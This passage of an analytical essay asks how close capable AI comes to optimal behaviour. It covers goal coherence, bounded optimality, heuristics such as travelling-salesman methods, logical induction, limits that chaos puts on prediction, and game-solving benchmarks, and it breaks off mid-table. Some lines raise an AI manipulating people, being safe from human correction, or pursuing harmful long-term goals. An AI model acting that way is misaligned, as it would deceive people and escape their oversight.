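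This answer is a large concession, because if developers can train for rare properties, rarity is little reason to doubt that capable AI will come close to optimizing its training goal. The remaining question is what form its failures will take. To investigate this, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. They found that this share rises as models reason for longer.

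### Many drives instead of one goal

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the forum user DragonGod thinks that deep learning is unlikely to produce a strongly coherent system, informally defined as one whose ultimate goals never change. More precisely, the decisions of such a system approximately maximize expected value under a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod thinks that no animal fits this description.

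DragonGod prefers shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form. It treats a value as an influence on decisions. Particular situations activate this influence, and rewards strengthen or weaken it. For example, someone might be careful with money at the supermarket and careless with it on holiday, and no fixed exchange rate between money and enjoyment would explain both.

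The main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals pass on their genes. Mammals acquired fear, playfulness, friendship and love this way, and they now value some of these things for their own sake rather than wanting to pass on their genes above everything else. Deep learning also selects systems for their performance on an objective, so DragonGod expects it to produce systems that run whatever computations improved performance in the past. Such computations resemble heuristics, which may also be a sound response to limited computing power.

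DragonGod labels all this low-confidence speculation. The evolutionary evidence shows that selecting for a goal need not produce an agent that wants that goal. It is weaker evidence against coherence, because an agent can trade off many drives consistently, and a utility function can include all of them. DragonGod also accepts that agents tend to avoid strictly dominated choices such as the circular taxi trip. In this account, the pressure to avoid waste affects how the drives combine but doesn't replace them with one fixed ranking.

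A commenter on the post took a middle position, arguing that as an agent becomes more coherent, its drives interfere with each other less and it resolves the inconsistencies it notices in what it cares about most. The commenter thought the agent still would not maximize utility in everything, because that would require changing itself in ways its current preferences oppose. DragonGod made a similar point by asking another commenter whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximizer with a single simple utility function.

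Other commenters replied that an agent could refuse the pill and still build a machine that maximizes expected utility. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer directly, and that the search-like methods that produce capable systems don't produce maximizers. One critic then suggested putting an existing mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal. The critic called this inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea, but possible for anyone determined enough. Such a loop could choose only among plans the mind thought of and would depend on the mind's predictions of their results, so it might still make foreseeable mistakes despite its fixed goal.

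How goal-directed a system becomes may also depend on how it is trained. One commenter argued that predicting text is a broad objective, so it should not produce a narrow goal. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a much narrower set of results, and the commenter expected it to make models more sharply goal-directed. If so, models that learned mainly by predicting text are a poor guide to later ones.

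### Where this view and Yudkowsky's disagree

Yudkowsky expects a very capable system to look to people like a maximizer of expected utility. DragonGod disagrees and expects that no single fixed goal will explain the system's behaviour across different settings. If so, people will predict it better by asking which drives a situation activates.

Sohl-Dickstein expects that when a superintelligent AI fails to do what people want, its actions will vary unpredictably and serve no consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

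Yudkowsky's argument allows for mistakes that nobody could foresee, so random errors alone would not refute it. But people may be able to foresee that a system's decisions will vary for no good reason, even if they can't tell which ones will be wrong. They could then improve its results by having it make several attempts and combining the answers, which reduced random error when Hägele and colleagues tried it with one model. An efficient system would already do this wherever the benefit justified the extra attempts. Sohl-Dickstein's view implies that people will still be able to make such improvements to even very capable systems, and Yudkowsky's implies that they won't.

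## The view that limited computation keeps heuristics in use

A system with one fixed goal and no competing drives would still fall short of an optimal agent, because working out the best action takes time and hardware. Writers who stress this limit expect even very powerful systems to keep using heuristics. How much that matters depends on how far the heuristics fall short of optimal behavior and whether people can tell where they do so.

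### Why no machine can be the optimal agent

No real program can choose instantly, as an optimal agent does. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) illustrates this with tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time.

Planning and prediction both have this problem. An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to compare. An agent that is unsure about 300 yes-or-no facts, any of which may depend on the others, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. AIXI is the extreme case because it considers every computable hypothesis.

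Some problems are easy to solve despite having a huge number of possibilities. Twenty names have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, but a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than 100 comparisons. Nobody has found a fast method that works in every case for exact planning under uncertainty or exact probabilistic inference. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. Both problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of either one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that people have worked on for decades. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

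According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, these results mainly concern methods that use no randomness and solve every case exactly, and they set no practical bound on what an AI or a person can do. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways around them. Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones, an approximate answer may be nearly as good as the exact one, and people can sometimes change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots that navigate badly.

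A reader of the forum version, *Complexity no bar to AI*, replied that complexity theory is still a decent guide to what is difficult, especially for the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That seems right, and a problem's difficulty can depend greatly on the measure used.

### The travelling salesman

In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a map and return home by the shortest route. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible tours of *n* cities, or 181,440 for 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would finish 10 cities in less than a thousandth of a second. It would need almost two years for 20 cities and about 140 trillion years for 30.

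The nearest-neighbour heuristic, described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, starts at one city and always moves to the nearest unvisited one. It is very quick but can choose a poor route. Suppose the salesman lives on a straight road, with customers 1 km east, 2 km west, 5 km east and 10 km west. The heuristic visits them in that order, going back and forth past his home, and travels 1 + 3 + 7 + 15 + 10 = 36 km including the return home. Visiting both eastern customers first and then both western ones takes 30 km.

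Other rules do better. DIMACS's *Results Page* lists results from a public challenge for tour-finding programs, including a group of classic tour-building rules. *Approximate Traveling Salesman Algorithms* tests combinations of simple rules that take about *n*³ steps.

People work differently, and seem to group nearby cities into clusters and solve the map piece by piece. In the experiments in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), participants marked the clusters they saw in a set of points and drew a tour through the same points. In 52% of trials, the tour followed the participant's own clusters exactly. People are also quick. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, which covers maps of 10 to 120 cities, solution times grew roughly in proportion to the number of cities, or slightly more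 steeply.

The table compares these methods with two records that Gwern cites.

| Method | Cities | Extra length over the shortest tour |
|---|---|---|
| People, by eye | 10 | about 3% |
| People, by eye | 20 | about 8% |
| Classic tour-building rules | various | under 15% |
| Several simple rules combined | various | 2–3% |
| Best approximate solution by 2007 | 1,904,711 | at most 0.0474% |
| Exact solution | 85,900 | none |

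The maps differ, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the record tour of 1.9 million cities shows that a machine's solution can be almost as good as an optimum that remains out of reach. Mathematicians can prove that no tour is shorter than a certain length without finding the shortest one, and here the proof shows that an optimal agent with unlimited computation could shorten the record tour by at most about 1 km in every 2,100. Gwern notes that gaining the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation.

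Some hard problems are also hard to approximate. Suppose the salesman wants the lowest total air fare instead of the shortest distance, and fares can follow any pattern. Then no fast method can guarantee a total within even 100 times the minimum, unless fast exact methods exist too. This is again a worst-case result, and real fares are more regular, but it means that nobody can assume a fast method will come close to the optimum without looking at the particular problem.

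### The best program for a given machine

Since no program can match the optimal agent, Russell and Subramanian propose comparing a program only with others that the same machine could run. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected utility of running program *l* on machine *M* in a set of environments **E**, including anything the program loses by being slow. A bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = argmax over *l* in *L*(*M*) of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

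where *L*(*M*) is the set of programs the machine can run, and "argmax" picks out the one with the highest value. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, which can hold an enormous but finite number of programs. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, so some program always meets the standard, although nobody may know which.

The definition ranks whole programs because ranking individual decisions leads to a regress. Working out the ideal amount of thought for each decision also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself. A designer or a training process can settle this once for many decisions.

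Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail-sorting machine that must read the postcode on a letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. In a smaller example, they use three rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Acting on the rules' answers gives expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and an agent with no answer by then gets nothing.

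A single rule's value is its quality multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time. The slow rule has a quality of 0.7 and a 30% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The middle rule is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the quick one is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table adds two other cases with invented numbers. One has a known deadline of 6 seconds, and the other has no deadline but a penalty of 0.05 per second.

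| Rule | Random deadline, 0–10 seconds | Known deadline, 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (2 seconds) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Middle (5 seconds) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow (7 seconds) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.35 |

With a random deadline, the machine could also run the quick rule first, in case the deadline comes early, and then the middle one. That is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same as the middle rule alone, and no other sequence does better. So the machine should stop before it reaches the most accurate answer it could compute.

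A bounded-optimal program can therefore make mistakes that people foresee. Someone with all day to study a letter could use the slow rule, or a better one, and correct the machine. Whether a system is efficient relative to humans depends partly on how much time the system and the humans each have.

### Good enough, and when that is best

The economist Herbert Simon had argued decades earlier that people and firms can't optimize and should not try. He proposed "satisficing", which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. Every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person takes it without looking at the other five.

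Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable standard is bounded-optimal for some problems in which gathering information uses resources. Russell and Subramanian objected that the researchers who followed Simon could sometimes calculate the best standard to set, but never asked whether a differently designed agent would do better than one that satisfices.

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. The best heuristic for a situation is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking:

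*h*\* = argmax over *h* of ( E[utility of the result] − E[cost of time and effort] )

Each step of deliberation uses time and attention that could have achieved something elsewhere. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring to the decision, minus a penalty for deliberating. An agent should stop when no further step has positive value.

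In Lieder and Griffiths's account, people use simple rules that evolution and learning have largely adapted to their usual situations, rather than solving this equation in their heads. They think it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal, and some findings are against a perfect fit. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than would earn them the most, although psychologists more often criticize people for deciding too quickly.

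If training shapes AI as evolution and learning shaped people, capable systems will keep using heuristics but choose them well. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for this behavior in four DeepSeek and Qwen language models. Each model saw between 3 and 16 variables, the results of some trials and a logical rule, and had to find the pair of variables that determined the results. It could test one pair at a time, or go through the trials and rule out every pair that a trial contradicted.

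The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and used elimination more as the number grew. They switched less often, or hardly at all, when the logical rule meant that each trial eliminated few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn to use computation rationally without any explicit reward for saving it. The evidence suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the number of variables and trials explained only a small part of the variation in which method the models used, and models can adjust their choice in the right direction without making the best choice.

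### A market in unproved theorems

Yudkowsky left open which theory of rationality would suit reasoners with limited computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a partial answer for beliefs about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

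The reasoner works like a market. Each day it posts prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow process publishes proofs. The traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders, which must change smoothly as prices change. Each trader must run in polynomial time, so its daily running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

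Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the reasoner if the value of the trader's holdings, over all the possibilities that the proofs so far leave open, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

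They prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. The program lists every polynomial-time trader, gives each a budget and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain no more than $1/2ⁿ, whatever turns out to be true. These gains add up to less than $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), so the combined trader can't make unlimited profits. If any single trader could, the combined one could too, so no single trader can.

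This is a formal version of efficiency relative to humans, with fast traders in place of people. The reasoner can be wrong about many statements, but no fast trader can keep finding its mistakes and profiting from them. For example, the reasoner learns to give each digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 when the digits are too far along for any fast program to predict. An agent with unlimited computation would know every digit, but no fast trader can tell which of these probabilities are too high.

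The reasoner also learns reliable patterns long before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, so a reasoner that satisfies the criterion can still make any finite number of foolish mistakes first. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1. Simulating so many traders also makes the algorithm extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory neither sets an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor gives useful estimates of the computation it needs.

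Logical induction is also a theory of beliefs only. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) develops a theory of decisions, in which a rational agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn high rewards and follows those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner withstands the traders because it runs all their strategies itself, which takes more computation than any one of them uses. The proof suggests that, to be safe from human correction, a real machine would similarly need enough computation and some equivalent of every method that people might use against it.

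### Limits that bind people too

Some writers find computational limits reassuring. Gwern quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that, at least for now, computationally hard problems guarantee work for anyone able to make progress on them. Gwern answers that chess and Go are also computationally hard, and machines already play both better than people do. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that dangerous robots would only need better heuristics than the ones people got from evolution, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

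The same reply applies to foreseeable mistakes, because human brains have limited computation too. Limited computation lowers the system's result *s* but, unlike chance, doesn't affect the optimal agent's result *o*. It doesn't by itself raise *c*, the best result people could reach by correcting the system. For example, the best known tour of 1.9 million cities may well not be the shortest, but nobody can tell from the map which stretch to change.

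The reply fails when people have a different heuristic that works where the machine's fails, and they know when to overrule the machine. Suppose a program solves 95 of 100 problems, and a person solves 70, including the 5 that the program gets wrong. If the person overrules the program whenever they disagree, the score falls to 70. To raise the score above 95, the person needs some way to recognize those 5 problems.

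If two legs of a tour on a flat map cross, replacing them with two that don't cross makes the tour shorter. Someone who sees a crossing therefore knows how to improve the tour without knowing the shortest one. People can use this to improve tours produced by the nearest-neighbour heuristic, which often leaves crossings. They lost this advantage over good solvers once programmers added a rule that removes crossings.

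Language models have a similar weakness in dividing their own effort. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that an AI agent constantly has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in choosing its next action. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well six leading models divide their effort by giving them sets of six problems with a single budget for each set, equal to 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit.

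They then used the same model's results on each problem attempted separately to work out the best way to divide each budget. This division beat the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool access, and tied with it in the other. Under the tight budget, models most often missed problems they could have solved because they had used too much of it on others. Under the looser budget, they more often stopped after partial progress.

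The best division relies on hindsight, since it uses the model's success rate on every problem at every budget. An equal split is a more informative comparison because anyone could have proposed it beforehand. With the looser budget and no tools, it beat three of the six models. This result somewhat overstates how well the equal split performs, because a problem counted as solved if any recorded success fitted within its equal share of the budget. In another test with three models, the researchers ran fixed scheduling rules during the task. At least one rule beat the model's own choices in six of nine combinations of model and subject, but no rule was best in every subject.

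People can therefore predict that these models will often divide their effort badly, even without a correction that always works. Developers could build an equal split into a system with very little code. Other blind spots are harder to remove, such as KataGo's, which remained after training on the attacks that exposed it.

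## The view that many tasks leave little room above human skill

Limited computation keeps a real system below the optimal agent. On some tasks even the optimal agent can't do very well, because the result depends on chance or on details that nobody can measure. Headroom is the best possible performance on a task, *o*, minus the best human performance, *h*. The fourth view is that headroom is small on many of the tasks that matter.

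Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task that leave little room above human skill. Some, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others have a "low ceiling", meaning that nobody can do them well, however intelligent they are. The simplest example is predicting the toss of a fair coin, which a child and a superintelligence will both get right half the time. The dispute is over how many important tasks resemble coin tossing. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks still leave ample room above human skill.

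### How chaos limits prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that knowledge of the present is always approximate, and that in a chaotic system errors grow exponentially, so this knowledge soon becomes useless.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the next. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and the two possible paths then spread apart until the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5:

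error after *N* bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × initial error

An initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, at which point nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball much more precisely than an atom's width, so 12 bounces is the limit for any intelligence. At the same rate of error growth, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, so a millionfold improvement in precision only about quadruples the number of predictable bounces.

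The general rule is that the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. If errors double every *d* days, and a forecast becomes useless once an initial error δ has grown to Δ, then

horizon = *d* × log₂(Δ/δ)

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, since they allow about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Adding another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. A superintelligence could design better instruments and models, but even large improvements in them would add relatively little time to the forecast.

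Weather forecasting seems to be one of these tasks. Heninger and Johnson write that current simulations are useful for about 10 days, after which historical averages do better. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the error in today's starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, which is consistent with errors doubling roughly every day and a half.

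The true gain may be even smaller, because errors grow faster at small scales. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) explains that improving the resolution of a model and its observations from 10 km to 5 km extends the forecast only slightly, and improving it to 2.5 km adds even less. If the first halving gained 12 hours, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, no number of halvings would gain a full day. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of finite limit in 1969.

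Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, contest the usual two-week limit on weather prediction. For 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for the starting conditions that would make GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, best reproduce the weather that followed. The adjusted conditions cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted to 33 days.

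The search used the later weather as its target, so nobody can yet make such forecasts in advance. The adjustments may also partly compensate for errors in GraphCast. In a different model, Pangu-Weather, the same starting conditions reduced error by 21% at best. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions unchanged, adjusted GraphCast itself, and got a similar improvement. Selz and Craig, whose study Sidik summarizes, found that small errors grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere. The two-week figure may be wrong, but even in the adjusted forecasts, errors grew exponentially for most of the first two weeks.

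Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Old weather records can't be used to predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, but they can be used to estimate how often it rains there in April. Heninger and Johnson note that even these statistics can become unpredictable if the system's overall pattern also changes chaotically. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

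### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of a performance ceiling to human affairs. They think machines beat people so thoroughly at chess because people calculate slowly, and that calculation speed doesn't matter in most real work. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and they think people are already close to that limit.

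They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think existing tests of persuasion provide little evidence about the second task because the subjects had little to lose. Some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose at most a £20 bonus by giving it to charity.

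Irreducible error limits how far an AI can surpass human skill, as a hypothetical election shows. Suppose the best possible forecast from all public information gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A forecast's score is the squared difference between its stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better.

| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% (knows nothing) | 0.25 |
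| 60% (ten points off) | 0.22 |
| 70% (best possible) | 0.21 |

A forecaster who is ten points off has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing. An optimal agent with the same information would score only 0.01 better.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are imprecise because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience. In the example, poor calibration accounts for all the remaining room for improvement, so the size of that allowance could determine the result. By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI may have reached a ceiling at the human level, or it may be passing through that level as it improves.

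They also compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. But a person with a chess program can play its moves and do as well as the program. Letting people use AI raises *h* to at least *s* almost by definition, so this comparison doesn't measure how close unaided people are to the limit.

### Long-term strategy and everyday judgement

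The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect added intelligence to help less the further ahead a plan reaches. A company can't test a ten-year strategy in advance the way an engineer can test a bridge design, and the strategy's success depends on many other people whose actions are hard to foresee. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm that AI runs entirely. They think the AI engineers would give a firm a great advantage, and that replacing the human chief executive with an AI would add a small advantage at most.

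Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

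This is weak evidence about machines. Boards may choose chief executives for their contacts or confidence, so the executives' scores don't show how much intelligence would help. Average scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, so ability may matter somewhat even within this group. And the range of human scores may be too narrow to support much inference about a system far outside it.

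Readers of the essay raised other doubts. One pointed out that scientists also make long-term plans. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. Another noted that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman's title implies that none will work.

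The economics writer Noah Smith suggests more broadly in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026) that people may be close to the theoretical maximum in a few abilities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and combining them into judgement. He accepts that AI is now solving famous problems in mathematics. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but only sensible about where to have lunch. AI might far surpass Tao in mathematics and still never give much better advice about lunch than a thoughtful person, because the information available about what somebody will enjoy is limited.

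Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, more polishing makes little difference. Smith presents this as a possibility, and nobody has measured the best possible advice on a question such as what to have for lunch. Before AlphaGo, Go masters underestimated how far they were from perfect play, even though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. People are probably no better at estimating how good judgement can get.

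### Whether the ceiling is where people think it is

Irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. In the forum discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Gwern points out that a coin toss is random to a person but may not be to a robot that watches the coin with a high-speed camera. In the election example, a private poll that moved the candidate's chance to 95% would lower the best possible score from 0.21 to about 0.05. An agent that can gather more information can therefore improve the best performance available to it, within the limits of physics.

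*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also imply that humans can't achieve much, since their plans too depend on predicting a chaotic world. But humans evidently can, because the world also contains a great deal of regularity. The room for improvement above human skill therefore depends on how much regularity people have yet to find. Anyone who claims that little remains would have to explain why AI will find no more of it, without also predicting that human science is about to stop. This seems right as a reply to the claim that there is a general ceiling on skill, but it gives no reason to expect large gains on any particular task.

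Smith himself suggests that economics or turbulence might follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine could use. He compares them to language, where linguists spent decades failing to find simple laws that would let a computer converse, and language models then learned to do it from examples.

### Options outside the game

Even if one method of reaching a goal leaves little room above human skill, other methods may leave more. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess besides playing better moves, such as annoying the opponent, offering a bribe of sweets, switching pieces while the opponent looks away, or paying the referee. Yudkowsky thinks nearly every real problem is like this, because most things in the world affect many others.

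The same reply applies to persuasion. Barak and Edelman observe that being cleverer than a dog is little help in persuading it to give up a bone. But the owner can still get the bone by offering the dog a sausage or waiting until it falls asleep.

Yudkowsky's claim has limits, which his entry partly acknowledges. A pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon through gravity, but presumably no AI could use this to control anything. Having more options also doesn't guarantee a good one. For example, being able to bribe people doesn't help someone forecast next month's weather.

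### Controlling a system instead of predicting it

Heninger concludes from pinball that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy in a system they can't predict, but his own account of professional players suggests otherwise. They keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Commenters in the forum discussion said good players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

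Frequent correction prevents errors from accumulating. Suppose a machine could nudge Heninger's ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce. The machine would need to predict only one bounce ahead, and the error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction, however many bounces there were.

Gwern argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple systems hold it in place with magnets. An upside-down pendulum stays upright without any prediction if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. People who can't forecast hurricanes months ahead can still reduce the damage by changing tax and insurance rules so that fewer people build on the coast.

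All this requires access to the system and some means of acting on it. An AI that only answers questions about an election can't keep correcting the election's course. A campaign can, but rival campaigns will be pushing the other way. The limit set by chaos therefore matters most for pure forecasting and for plans that nobody can adjust once started.

### Speed and copies

Machines can also gain power without better judgement. Smith's main example is copying, since anyone with money can build more data centres and run more AI systems, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. He also expects AI to speed up trial-and-error learning in factories, because it can monitor thousands of sensors at once. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecaster that researched a question in five minutes for $8, where a team of human experts might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

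Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Suppose a trader wins 51% of even bets when everyone else wins 50%. This hardly matters on a single bet, but the trader has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and about a 98% chance after 10,000. A task can therefore leave a lot of room above human skill even when each decision leaves little, if a system can make enough decisions and the errors are independent.

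### What a low ceiling implies about optimal agents

The fourth view implies that superhuman AI will be close to optimal on tasks where the best possible performance is only slightly above the best human performance. Suppose the best people score 60 and the best possible score is 62. Any superhuman system must score above 60, so it is within two points of an optimal agent. If the best possible score were 100, a superhuman system could still be almost 40 points short.

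Reaching the optimum may also take less skill. Barak and Edelman note that once a forecast extends past the point where a system becomes unpredictable, even the most sophisticated agent can't beat a simple baseline such as the historical average. A simple program that predicts the average then does about as well as an optimal agent. For the same reason, mistakes that people can foresee lower the score only slightly on such tasks. In the example, human corrections to a system that scores 61 could add at most one point.

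When a task leaves little room above human skill, near-optimal performance is both easier to reach and less valuable. People who hold this view can agree with Yudkowsky that a very capable AI will make no significant mistake that people can foresee, but they disagree with him about how much the AI would gain by avoiding such mistakes.

A near-optimal score is also little help in predicting which action a system will choose. If ten strategies for a company have almost the same expected result, a system could pick any of them and still be close to optimal, so an observer who works out the single best strategy may predict its behaviour badly.

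This view is more reassuring if the tasks that decide a conflict are ones that leave little room above human skill. Barak and Edelman think that an AI with harmful long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage over people with AI tools, because better long-range planning helps little. But they expect AI to surpass people at hacking and software engineering, so people would need equally good tools to defend themselves in those areas.

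## How close game-playing programs come to perfect play

In some games, a computer can work out the result of every legal move, so researchers can compare a program with perfect play as well as with people and other programs. They can't do this for business strategy, because nobody can calculate the best possible one.

### Games with exact answers

In a two-player game without chance or hidden information, every position has a definite value, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. A move is a mistake if it worsens that value for the player who makes it. The 2007 checkers proof doesn't cover every position a player could reach, but Connect Four is small enough for a solver to evaluate any position exactly. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column.

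Chess is far too large to solve completely, but computers have solved its endings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) explains that a program builds a list of solved positions, called a tablebase, by working backwards from final positions such as checkmates and giving each position a value based on the positions one move later. A player who looks up moves in a tablebase never makes a mistake, whereas an ordinary chess program, or engine, can play from any position but usually can't guarantee that its move is best. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the Lichess user revoof announced the first free tablebase for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, compared with the 32 pieces at the start of a game.

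### Connect Four and Chomp

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores where those moves lead. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small agents of this type on Connect Four and Chomp and checked their moves against exact solvers.

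Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. There are no draws, so in every position one of the players can force a win.

For each game and type of training, the researchers recorded 60 games that the agents played against themselves. They also tested the agents on a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

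| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver | Matches on random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
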